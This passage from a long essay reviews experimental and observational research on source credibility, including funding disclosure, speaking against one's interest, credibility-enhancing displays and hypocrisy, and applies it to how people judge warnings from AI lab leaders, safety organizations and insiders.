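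The trial's result made a larger difference. The psychiatrists rated negative results more credible than positive ones (5.10 versus 4.29), and the gap was the same whether or not the summary mentioned a sponsor. Perhaps they already assumed that companies pay for most positive findings about drugs, and so learned little from a disclosure. Readers who assume that everyone in AI has a stake might react in the same way to a line about funding.

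*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes an experiment in which general practitioners read abstracts that gave no information about money, named the funder, or disclosed both the funder and the authors' financial conflicts. Naming the funder alone changed their rating of the treatment's benefit by only 0.1 points. Disclosing the authors' conflicts as well lowered it by 0.8 points compared with no information. The margin of error ran from a fall of 1.7 to no change, which rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If the pattern is real, doctors care more about money that reaches the researcher personally than about money that pays for the research. An equivalent comparison in AI would be between a researcher who owns shares in a lab and one whose institute gets a grant.

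Members of the public seem to react more strongly to company involvement than these doctors did. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told American adults about a planned study of the health effects of trans fats. Each of the 15 versions named a different set of partners, drawn from Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a nonprofit. In the first of three experiments, 526 people rated how fairly they expected the partnership to behave, for example whether it would hide findings that didn't suit its members. Including a company clearly lowered people's opinion of the partnership, which in turn affected whether they saw the research as a legitimate source of knowledge.

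The participants were likely to notice Kellogg's, because only the partners differed between versions and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't name them afterwards. But a doctor skimming a summary may miss the funding line. This could explain part of the difference between the studies, and it suggests that a funding note at the bottom of a report on AI will affect readers less than a newspaper headline about the same grant.

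### Nonprofits, foundations and rich donors

Safety organizations get most of their money from philanthropy, so drug companies and cereal makers are imperfect comparisons for their donors. A few experiments include a funder or partner more like those donors.

In the food study, the nonprofit was the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Besley and colleagues did not predict its effect, because earlier work on conflicts of interest had not examined how people see nonprofit partners. They cite other research showing that people trust nonprofit scientists less than university scientists but more than industry scientists. The study's design also favored the nonprofit. The researchers chose the group partly because students in a pretest liked it better than similar organizations, and the description of the partnership did not mention who funds it. People who argue about AI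 safety organizations usually start by asking who funds them.

Charles Cho and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment about global warming. They built websites that used arguments from either real grassroots groups or astroturf organizations, which look like citizens' movements but serve a company or an industry. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011) reports that they tested more than 200 college students and varied only what a site claimed about the science and what it disclosed about its funding. According to *Astroturfing works* (2011), a blog post about the experiment, some sites had no funding label. Others were labeled as funded by donations "by people like you", by Exxon-Mobil or by grants from the Conservation Heritage Fund. A control group of 78 students saw no website.

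Students who had used the astroturf sites became more uncertain about what causes global warming. That main result concerns the sites' arguments rather than their funding labels, but the foundation label resembles what a safety organization might put on its own site. A student who reads "Conservation Heritage Fund" learns that a foundation paid, but not who supplied the money or what that person wants. Someone who reads that Coefficient Giving funded a report on AI learns about as little unless they know about Dustin Moskovitz and his early investment in Anthropic.

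Research on political advertising deals more directly with rich donors who fund groups with public-spirited names. In *Attacks without Consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which everyone saw the same attack advertisement, but the named sponsor was either a candidate, a party or an independent group. Voters tend to punish candidates for attacking their opponents, and the candidates did better when a party or, especially, an independent group attacked for them.

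That advantage depends partly on viewers not knowing who is behind the group. In an earlier experiment, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) varied the amount and form of information people received about the interests behind an unknown group's attack. According to the abstract on Election Law Blog, people supported the attacked candidate more once they had seen who the donors were.

Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) then varied the kind of donor. They showed participants an invented attack ad from either a candidate or an unknown group. Some participants also learned, from a news report or a disclaimer in the ad, that the group relied on small donors or on large ones. The group's ad worked better than the candidate's when participants were not told about the donors, but the two were equally effective when they were told. Groups with small donors did no better than groups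 with large ones.

That last result is probably the most relevant in this literature for safety organizations. It suggests that people trust a group less when they learn that particular interests back it, and that having many small donors instead of one very rich one doesn't help. An organization that replaced a billionaire funder with 10,000 small donors might become more independent without becoming much more credible. The evidence is thin, however. Viewers had no other reason to trust an unfamiliar group that was attacking a politician, whereas an established AI researcher has a record that people can look up.

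Disclosure also only reduced the group's persuasiveness to that of an ordinary candidate, whose interest in winning is obvious, and people evidently still listen to candidates. The comparable speaker in AI would be a lab executive. The experiments imply that a nonprofit with well-known industry donors might be about as persuasive as that executive, rather than having no influence.

### An attack on a chatbot's neutrality

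The most recent experiment concerns AI directly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six economic beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Each of the 2,144 participants held at least one of these beliefs and discussed it with ChatGPT in a three-round conversation. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

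Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about Sam Altman's politics and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden. Both gifts were real, so the researchers could try to discredit him with members of either party without deceiving anyone.

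On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw a blank screen, 0.93 points in the group warned about training data, and 0.86 points in the group whose warning also mentioned Altman. The two warnings therefore reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 23% and 28%, with a margin of error on the second figure from 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up the belief altogether dropped from 34% to 22%. The general warning made no detectable difference.

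Most of the reduction appeared without any mention of money. The text about training data said that ChatGPT might "inadvertently" favour the other side, which raises a suspicion of knowledge bias rather than lying. Adding Altman's political donations took the reduction from 23% to 28%, a difference well within the margin of error. On this evidence, critics of a safety organization might do as much damage by portraying its staff as sincere people from one political camp as by listing its donors. The comparison is loose, though, because Altman's donations to politicians did not pay for the message, as a grant to a safety organization does.

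DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who received the strongest warning wrote more during the conversation and argued back more, though the researchers had expected that people might stop paying attention to a source they thought was biased. Those people still moved toward the economists' view, but by less. The result doesn't fit well with the idea that listeners use a suspect source mainly as an excuse to stop thinking, though talking to a chatbot demands more attention than glancing at a headline.

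The source attacked in the experiment was a chatbot explaining economics, not a person speaking about AI risk, and the alleged bias was partisan rather than financial. The result applies most clearly to AI warnings when politicians present concern about AI as the other party's cause. The experiment also shows that discounting a source can do harm. ChatGPT was defending the view that most economists hold, so participants who resisted it because of the warning were more likely to keep a belief that the experts consider wrong.

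### Motives that listeners forgive

The Yale students also judged the fairness of each article, and their judgments depended on what they had believed beforehand. Students thought a trusted author's conclusion followed from the facts in 72% of cases when they had already agreed with it, but in only 50% when they had disagreed or had no opinion. For distrusted authors, the figures were 51% and 37%. Students were therefore about as likely to think a conclusion followed from the facts when it came from a distrusted author and they had already agreed with it as when it came from a trusted author and they had not.

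*Persuasive messages with ulterior motives* (Solis-Moreira, 2020) describes how Tito Grillo and Cristiane Pizzutti studied the same tendency when the speaker had an obvious motive. After Brazil's 2018 presidential election, Brazilians read an economist's praise for the new president's economic policy, and some of them also learned that the economist wanted a government job. People who agreed with him trusted him even when they knew this. In a second experiment, participants played customers buying a laptop. They noticed the salesperson's motive when the pitch was uniformly positive, but those who liked the brand trusted the pitch more than those who didn't.

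Listeners who agreed with the message could see the speaker's ulterior motive but chose not to hold it against the speaker. Grillo and Pizzutti think people do this to protect their self-image, because doubting someone who shares your opinion means doubting yourself a little. When the message contradicted the listener's opinion, an ulterior motive increased the listener's distrust.

Even a fair-minded listener could reasonably show some of this leniency. In the worked example, half of the speakers would warn whatever the facts. After hearing a warning, a listener who is already sure that the risk is real will put the chance that the speaker is one of these at 56%. A listener who is sure that the risk is imaginary will put it at 91%, because honest experts would seldom warn about an imaginary risk. The two disagree about the speaker's honesty only because they disagree about AI. When people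 who worry about AI trust a safety researcher and people who don't worry suspect her, neither side is necessarily reasoning badly, but their opinions of her give them no new evidence about the risk.

A source's credibility also matters less to people who already have an opinion on the topic. Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility had its largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, on people who had no opinion and knew little about the topic. That effect had dropped to 0.35 by the second test. Among people who already had an opinion, the effect was between 0.24 and 0.33 at first, depending on how much they knew, and under 0.2 later.

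The unfamiliar topics in the meta-analysis were things like invented products and the platforms of organizations that don't exist. AI catastrophe may once have belonged in that category, but after the agent break-ins and public warnings of 2026, people who follow the news probably have at least a rough opinion about it. The smaller figures therefore fit them better, while the larger one may still apply to someone hearing about the subject for the first time.

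### Less trust does not mean equally less belief

A large loss of trust in a speaker can reduce belief in what the speaker says only slightly. In the Yale experiment, an average of about 90% of the students rated each trusted source trustworthy before they read anything, compared with 11% for each distrusted source. The gap in trust was nearly 80 points, but the gap in how many students changed their opinion was only 16 points. Students said the author had presented the facts fairly in 55% of cases when the article carried a distrusted name, compared with 66% when it carried a trusted one.

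These percentages measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much belief changes with trust. But the difference makes sense, since readers who distrust an article's author can still find its facts and arguments convincing.

Something similar happens in medicine. Besley and colleagues summarize a review of 20 articles on financial ties. Most of the studies found that people say they worry about such ties and want to know about them. In the few experiments, disclosing industry money made people think less of the research and trust the researchers less. Yet conflicts of interest did not seem to make patients substantially less likely to enrol in a clinical trial, presumably because they had other reasons for taking part, such as hope of a treatment.

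In the chatbot experiment, the stronger warning left people's agreement with the mistaken belief 0.22 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been. It lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10, perhaps because many of them saw the bias as specific to ChatGPT. Their rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been fell by 0.31, more than its actual influence on them did. People asked to assess a suspect speaker may therefore overstate how well they resisted persuasion.

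The experiments measured different things, so they can't all answer the same question about AI. Besley and colleagues measured what people thought of a research partnership, and participants didn't have to decide whether trans fats are harmful. The advertising experiments measured support for a candidate, which is closer to measuring whether the message worked. A poll showing that most people distrust lab leaders who talk about catastrophe would not mean that their warnings have no effect, or that the public thinks AI is safe.

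### Where disclosure goes wrong

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) showed that disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, can make an audience's judgments less accurate. They asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the researchers disclosed this arrangement, the advisers exaggerated more. Participants discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than they would have been without the disclosure.

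One explanation is strategic, as in the cheap talk model, where advisers exaggerate more when they expect listeners to discount their advice. The other is moral, in that an adviser who has admitted a conflict may feel that he has given fair warning and that the listener must now look after himself. Either could apply to a lab leader who opens a speech by admitting that he has a stake in AI, but the advisers in the jar experiment lacked much of what restrains such a person in public. They had no reputation to protect, and no rival expert would check their figures.

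Disclosure may also affect only the organizations that are already open about their funding. The legal scholar Heather Gerken has argued that political groups that keep their donors secret should have to say so in their advertisements. *Examining the effect of disclaimer options*, a research proposal, reports that its authors knew of no experiment that had tested such a label. Without the label, a safety organization that lists its donors gives critics something to quote, while a secretive lobby group on either side of the AI debate avoids the loss of credibility.

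Even an honest and prominent disclosure helps only if people can tell which view the interest favours. Almost everyone knows which view of global warming would benefit Exxon-Mobil. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants responded when they read which party the chatbot supposedly favoured, but not when they read only that it might be biased in some direction. Learning that a safety organization's main donor also owns shares in an AI lab is closer to reading the general statement, because such shares can be a reason either to raise the alarm or to keep quiet.

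## Experiments on speaking or acting against one's own interest

Some speakers clearly stand to gain or lose from being believed, unlike a donor who owns AI shares, whose interest could run either way. An engineer who warns about balconies that her own firm built, for example, makes a statement against interest, a claim that would harm her if people believed it. Kelley's augmentation principle predicts that tenants will find her more credible as a result. Experiments since the 1960s mostly support that prediction when speakers give up something of their own, but the support is weaker when speakers go against the interests of a group they belong to.

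### The criminal and the candidate for mayor

In the classic experiment, *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, an invented career criminal. He argued for stricter and more powerful courts in one version and for more lenient courts in another. Other people read the same arguments attributed to a prosecutor. According to Aronson's textbook *The Social Animal*, the criminal failed to persuade readers when he argued for lenient courts, and their opinions even moved slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

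The move in the opposite direction isn't necessarily a mistake. If criminals complain about the courts, perhaps the courts are doing their job.

Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites a criminal who argues against his own interest as an example of trustworthiness, on the view that people with integrity can do this. But he also knows from experience how easily a criminal can avoid punishment, so readers may have believed him because he seemed well informed. The same two explanations apply to an insider at an AI lab who says that her employer's safety tests are poor. People who believe her may be impressed by what she is risking or by her having seen the tests.

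Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) came closer to separating the possible reasons in their experiment with the candidate for mayor. In the scenario, as Wood describes it, a company in a small western town was polluting the local river. It could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The candidate, a lawyer, always argued for protecting the river. The researchers varied whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. They also varied whether he had past ties to industry or to environmental interests.

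When the speaker defended the river to environmentalists, participants thought the audience had influenced what he said. They judged him insincere, and he was less persuasive than when he told company workers the same thing. A background in environmental causes also made him less persuasive than a background in industry, although participants still thought he was sincere.

A lab leader who warns of catastrophe at an AI safety conference is like the candidate speaking to environmentalists. The same warning should be more convincing when given to shareholders. In practice, though, a famous executive's speech quickly reaches both audiences, and people may disagree about which one he wanted to please. An engineer who became worried after ten years of building AI products is like the lawyer with a background in industry, because her listeners would have expected her to play down the danger.

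### How reliable the bonus is

In 1978 Wood listed nine earlier works in which listeners generally rated speakers who took an unexpected position as more honest and impartial, and were more persuaded by them. Listeners also tended to rate these speakers as more expert, although giving something up doesn't add to a speaker's knowledge. People who admire a speaker's sacrifice may therefore overestimate what the speaker knows.

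The effect did not always appear. Wood suggests that some experiments failed to find it because participants had never formed the expectation that the speaker was supposed to violate. Few researchers had checked whether participants held that expectation, so it is hard to tell whether the theory or the setup was at fault. In her own follow-up, she asked a separate group of 79 students how likely the speaker was to take a given position.

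Most of these experiments compare a speaker who says the expected thing with one who says the unexpected thing, so any difference could be a penalty for the first or a bonus for the second. Wood reports that Koeske and Crano (1968) also included a speaker about whom listeners had no expectations. Compared with that speaker, the predictable one was slightly less credible but just as persuasive. If that held generally, the difference in persuasion would be almost entirely a bonus. A safety organization that said what everyone expected would lose little influence, and an insider who said something unexpected would gain a lot. However, this is one old study, and the funding experiments described above did find penalties.

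Politicians ought to be a hard test of whether speaking against one's own interest earns trust, because people suspect them of acting strategically in everything. In three studies, Combs and Keller (*Politicians and trustworthiness*, 2010) showed participants political content in which a candidate either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. Participants found the candidate who praised his opponent more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him. The results did not depend on party.

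The closest equivalent in AI to a candidate praising an opponent would be a lab leader saying that a competitor tests its models more carefully than his own company does. That would hurt his standing with customers and be hard to dismiss as marketing. General warnings about AI are a weaker equivalent because they criticize the competitor's product as much as his own. The political result may also depend on how rarely candidates praise each other. If every lab leader started praising rivals, listeners would presumably come to see it as politeness.

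### Giving up your own interest or your group's

In the early experiments, speakers who surprised their audience nearly always did so by going against a personal interest. Petty and colleagues noticed this and asked what happens when the interest belongs to a group. In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening paragraph of a letter about who should receive free tuition at another university. The writer, Bill Johnston, was a Black student whose parents had not attended that university. All the participants were white, and none had parents who had studied at Ohio State, so they had no personal stake in the answer.

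Half of the participants read that only one student would get the scholarship and that Johnston was a finalist. He recommended either himself or another finalist, David Matthews. The other half read that the scholarships would go to a single group. Johnston recommended either his own group, minority students, or a group he did not belong to, the children of alumni. The paragraph gave no arguments, so readers could judge him only by whom he favored. Participants then rated how trustworthy, sincere and honest he seemed, on scales from -3 to +3.

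Johnston's average rating was 0.83 when he recommended himself and 1.86 when he recommended Matthews. It was 1.36 when he recommended his own group and 0.87 when he recommended the other group. If sacrifice builds trust, his rating should have been higher when he went against his group, not lower, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that he gained nothing by going against his group.

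Readers' surprise, on the same kind of scale, rose from 0.49 to 2.13 when he passed over himself and from -1.26 to 1.56 when he passed over his group. The second increase was, if anything, larger, but only the first came with more trust. So surprise alone doesn't make people trust a speaker, and they also need an explanation for it that reflects well on him.

The participants' explanations fit that reading. When asked why Johnston had written his letter, 39% of those who saw him recommend Matthews called him selfless, and 20% of those who saw him recommend himself called him selfish. Nobody used either description in the group versions, which fits the idea that going against a group looks partly disloyal.

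The experiment had an obvious weakness because minority students and children of alumni differ in more than whether Johnston belongs to them. Asking for free tuition for alumni families might look a bit odd from any writer. Petty and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 48 people in which the writer was either a Black student with no alumni parents or a white student with alumni parents, and each argued for one group or the other. Again, people were much more surprised when the writer favored the other group, but they trusted him no more (1.42 against 1.38).

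Only about 16 people read each version in the first experiment, so it could have missed a modest gain in trust. The follow-up makes a large gain unlikely. Neither experiment involved a danger to anyone, and a reader might forgive disloyalty more easily in someone trying to prevent a disaster than in someone allocating tuition.

If the distinction does carry over, an AI employee's admirers will emphasize her personal sacrifice in giving up shares, while her critics will emphasize the colleagues she embarrassed. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the experiments suggest that the first will make people trust her and the second will reduce that trust.

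Whether listeners see a group also matters. Petty and colleagues point out that a loose collection of people may not seem to have a common interest that a member could violate. The staff of one lab, with the same employer and share price, surely look like a group. "AI researchers" may not, in which case a professor who criticizes the field would be less likely to seem disloyal but would also surprise people less.

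Petty and colleagues add that going against one's own interest doesn't surprise people who expect it. The first lab employee to say in public that AI might kill everyone probably astonished people. After the many warnings of 2026, an audience might expect people at AI labs to talk this way, in which case a warning would gain no extra credibility from going against the speaker's interest, however much the speaker loses by giving it.

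### Trust can make people read less

Listeners also scrutinize a speaker's arguments less when they trust him. Priester and Petty (1995) varied whether a speaker took the expected position and whether his arguments were strong or weak. According to a summary by Petty and colleagues, participants thought the speaker was more honest when he went against expectation, but the quality of his arguments then made less difference to their opinions. This was clearest among people who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People who scored high checked the arguments whether or not the speaker took the expected position.

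Going against a group should have the opposite effect, because it surprises readers without reassuring them. Petty and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which 288 students read a newspaper article proposing free tuition in return for two years of service to the university. Some versions reserved the program for minority students and others for the children of alumni, and the writer belonged to one of these groups. One strong argument was that the savings would pay for outstanding professors and Nobel prize winners, while one weak argument was that they could pay for paint, shrubbery and new mowing equipment.

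The students then rated the program on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the difference between the average ratings after strong and weak arguments. A large difference means that the students noticed how good the arguments were.

| Readers | Writer favored his own group | Writer favored the other group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| Those who enjoy thinking | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Those who enjoy it less | -0.35 | 1.62 |

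The average reader hardly distinguished arguments about Nobel prize winners from arguments about shrubbery when the writer backed his own group, but did so clearly when he backed the other group. Nearly all of this change came from people who don't usually enjoy thinking.

The extra attention helped only writers with strong arguments. With strong arguments, the program was rated 5.94 when the writer went against his group and 5.04 when he supported it. With weak arguments, the ratings were 4.65 and 4.83. One unplanned result complicates this a little, because across both kinds of argument, the Black writer won more support when he favored alumni families than when he favored minority students (5.62 against 4.75). The white writer's choice made almost no difference. Petty and colleagues suggest that their white participants may have paid more attention to what the Black writer wanted. The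 effect on scrutiny was similar for both writers.

They also acknowledge that they never compared personal and group interest in the same reading experiment, and relied on earlier work for personal interest. They didn't measure surprise and reading in the same people either, so the claim that surprise affects how people read is still a plausible guess.

For AI, the pattern implies that a lab employee who criticizes the lab without giving anything up should bring good evidence, because people will examine it. Journalists interviewing someone who has visibly given up a fortune could usefully ask less about the money and more about what she saw.

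### Sincere and biased, commercial and honest

Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty examined sincere but biased speakers, like the candidate with the environmental past, more directly in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020). They found that people distinguish bias from dishonesty, and that a source who seems biased loses credibility even if people consider them honest, knowledgeable and likable.

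In another paper that year, the same researchers studied how people react when a source changes sides. People expect a biased person to keep defending the same side and a dishonest person to say whatever is useful at the time. They were therefore more surprised when a biased source changed position than when a dishonest one did. The biased source's change could also be more persuasive, apparently because people assumed that only strong new evidence would have moved someone so committed.

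On this account, the most persuasive convert to worrying about AI would be someone everybody considered a sincere enthusiast. Someone known for acting out of financial interest would gain much less credibility by saying the same thing. Likewise, if a well-known campaigner announced that she had been wrong and the danger was small, people who thought her sincere but one-sided would have reason to take notice.

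People assume that companies are after money and doubt them when they claim nobler motives. Bart Terwel and colleagues (2009) studied this with carbon capture and storage, in which companies trap carbon dioxide from power plants or factories and pump it underground. Dutch participants generally trusted environmental organizations more than industrial ones, but they trusted an industrial company more when it gave commercial reasons for taking part than when it said it was acting for the environment. The commercial reasons matched what participants already believed about the company's motives, so the company seemed honest.

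Gerdien de Vries and colleagues found in *Sustainability or Profitability?* (2015) that people readily suspected an energy company of greenwashing (making itself look greener than it is) when it invested in environmental measures. They suspected it less when the company said the investment made economic sense.

This is compatible with the story of the criminal, who gained by saying what nobody expected, because the audiences could verify different things. Joe Napolitano asked for a policy that would plainly hurt him. An oil company gives up nothing by professing concern for the climate, and the claim is flattering, so people treat it as advertising. Admitting to a commercial motive is mildly unflattering, which makes it believable.

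AI labs tend to say that their purpose is to benefit humanity. The carbon storage experiments suggest that people would trust them more if they said plainly that they also expect to make a great deal of money and that safety is good for business. Admitting this would not make their other claims true, and advisers in the coin jar experiment exaggerated more after their conflict of interest was disclosed. The carbon storage experiments also measured trust in the company and suspicion of its motives, not whether people believed its claims about risk.

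### What people do

Listeners judge a speaker by his actions as well as his words, because words are easy to fake. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a theory of why in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009). People learn most of what they know from others, which makes them vulnerable to anyone who profits by spreading beliefs he doesn't hold. Henrich argues that humans evolved to protect themselves by looking for actions that would be foolish if the speaker did not believe his own words. He calls these actions credibility-enhancing displays. If a man says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe and then eats several, his companions have reason to think he means it.

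Acting on a claim can show sincerity without any suffering. Someone who knows that a mushroom is safe can eat it without harm, but a person lying about its safety would expect to be poisoned. Accounts of AI whistleblowers, by contrast, usually emphasize how much they suffered. Like other signals of sincerity, eating the mushroom shows only that the person believes it is safe, and he could be mistaken and die.

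The best field evidence comes from *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2018), a study of a solar panel campaign in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers in each town tried to persuade their neighbors to install panels through a joint program. Those who had installed panels through the program themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who hadn't.

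The volunteers chose for themselves whether to buy panels, so those who did may have been keener or lived on sunnier streets. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three online survey experiments, with 1,805 people in total, that varied whether participants read that the volunteer had installed panels. The effect appeared there too, apparently because installing panels convinced participants that the volunteer really believed in them.

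The solar panel study is about as close to real persuasion as this research gets, since the households spent their own money. Still, a neighbor with panels can also tell people what the installation was like and whether the bills went down, so he is better informed as well as more sincere, as with the criminal who spoke about the courts. Listeners can also buy solar panels themselves, whereas very few people who hear a warning about AI are training a large model that they could stop.

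### Hypocrisy

In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether a person's actions can undermine what they say. In large online surveys, Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy, and learned whether the researcher's own energy use was high or low. High energy use badly damaged the researcher's credibility and made participants less inclined to save energy themselves.

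Part of the researcher's loss of credibility was reasonable. Their flights and heating bills have no bearing on how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but an expert who can't follow their own advice may be asking too much of other people. In a second paper, published in 2019, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the researcher recommended, which is harder to justify. But researchers who had since cut their footprint recovered most of their credibility.

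Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a behavior falsely implies that the hypocrite doesn't engage in it. In their experiments, people judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied outright about their own conduct. They did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they did it too. These results suggest that people object more to the false impression than to the inconsistency.

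People also pay attention to how someone decides to make a sacrifice. The New Republic's *Science Behind Hillary Clinton's Trust Deficit* describes experiments in which anonymous strangers made economic decisions online. Those who did something others liked seemed much more trustworthy if they had acted without first weighing the costs and benefits, because a person who calculates might betray others for a large enough reward. The participants seemed to know this, since wanting to look trustworthy led them to act with less forethought.

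An employee who spends six months with a lawyer and an accountant before she criticizes her company may therefore look less admirable than one who walks out in a rage, but that would be a poor guide to which of them is right. Calculating what a protest will cost is different from checking the facts, though both look like hesitation from outside. Someone could check her evidence for months and then give up her shares without a second thought.

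### Warning about a technology while building it

None of these experiments used a speaker who builds the thing he warns about, and their results point to different predictions about how an audience would treat him. The result for the criminal suggests that people will believe him more if they think his warning could hurt his company, while the result for the climate researcher suggests they will believe him less if they think of his factories and data centers. The audience will respond to what it thinks his interest is, whether or not the warning really goes against it.

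The simplicity of the experiments seriously limits how well they apply to real lab leaders. Petty and colleagues told readers that Johnston was a finalist for a scholarship, and no one claimed that he secretly stood to gain if Matthews won. A real lab leader has opponents who will make that kind of claim about him. Johnston and Napolitano were also invented, so readers had no earlier opinion of them and could not look up their records, and the students who judged them had little reason to care about the answer.

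When people can't tell what a speaker's motive is, they may examine the arguments without trusting the speaker more, as Petty and colleagues' readers did with the writer who went against his group. That would be an acceptable result for a lab leader with good evidence.

Henrich's mushroom example seems at first to discredit AI developers who warn about the risks of what they build. A man who says that blue mushrooms are deadly while he fills his plate with them is either lying or reckless. Many people say roughly the same about AI executives who warn of extinction and release a new model the next month, and the natural inference is that these executives don't believe their own warnings.

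When someone acts against his own warning, how strongly this suggests that he doesn't believe it depends on who would bear the harm. A man who eats mushrooms he has called poisonous would bear all of it himself. A factory owner who says the river is becoming poisonous but goes on polluting it keeps the profits, while the whole town drinks the water. His conduct shows that he puts profit ahead of the town, but he could still be completely right about the river. The leader of an AI lab who warns of catastrophe is somewhere between the two. He would die in the catastrophe, but he shares that risk with eight billion people and the profits with far fewer. If he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, ambition could be enough to keep him building. His conduct is therefore some evidence that he doesn't believe his own warnings, though weaker evidence than the mushroom eater's, and better evidence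 about his character.

A lab leader may also say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because competitors would carry on. This is a respectable argument in principle. He can consistently call for every company to slow down while keeping pace until they do, just as a person can sincerely favor higher taxes without sending the government a voluntary check. But Attari, Krantz and Weber's second paper suggests that audiences will be less forgiving. Participants withdrew support from a policy because of the researcher's private conduct, even though one household's energy use makes no measurable difference to the climate. A lab's decisions make a much larger difference to AI, so its leader has less excuse for continuing and would presumably face more resentment.

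The experiments on honest hypocrites suggest an option for the head of an AI company who warns about AI risk, short of closing the company. He could say that he is building something he considers dangerous, that it is making him rich, and that people should judge his reasons for themselves. This avoids the false impression that Jordan and colleagues think people resent. It may also have limits, because their participants judged ordinary moral failings, and telling people that he may be helping to kill them is a far more serious admission.

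A display in Henrich's sense, such as withholding a profitable model for six months while competitors sold theirs, would be stronger evidence. The length of the delay matters because a company that only wanted publicity might also accept a week's delay. Outsiders would also need to know that the model was otherwise ready to sell, since a company whose product was late could claim it was delaying the release out of caution.

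## Observational studies: whether funding changes what people conclude

Audiences often discount what a speaker with a vested interest says, but experiments on audiences can't show whether that discount is justified. In the worked example, the right discount depended on how many interested speakers would say the same thing regardless of the facts. Medicine is a good field for estimating that number, because researchers have run thousands of comparable trials and most reports list the funder.

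### Drug trials and their sponsors

In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a margin of error from 1.17 to 1.37. At that rate, if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as low quality.

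Company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. This gives some support to the American physicians who trusted company-funded trials less even when the trials were rigorous.

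A rough calculation shows how much the 1.27 ratio should reduce confidence in a favorable company trial. Suppose that half of all tested drugs work, and that an independent trial reports success with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. For company trials to report success 1.27 times as often as independent trials, about 22% of them would have to report success regardless of whether the drug works. A favorable independent trial would then raise the probability that the drug works from 50% to 89%, while a favorable company trial would raise it to 74%. This reduction may be too large, because companies may choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, in which case some of the extra successes are real.

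Industry-funded studies don't always find larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger effects in the studies without company money. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with company money reached conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. Perhaps a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants accurate measurements from its animal studies but still prefers favorable written conclusions. An AI lab might similarly want accurate internal tests and a reassuring public summary of them.

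None of these figures measures how foundation funding affects conclusions. Lundh and colleagues compared companies with every other kind of sponsor, so they grouped charity grants with government grants. A foundation has no drug to sell, but its staff may be committed to a view of the problem their grants address.

### How tobacco companies paid for doubt

Tobacco is an unusually well-documented case of an industry paying to create doubt, because lawsuits exposed its internal papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) retells this history to compare tobacco companies with technology companies. In 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers, promising to work closely with those who safeguard public health. They privately accepted the scientists' conclusions.

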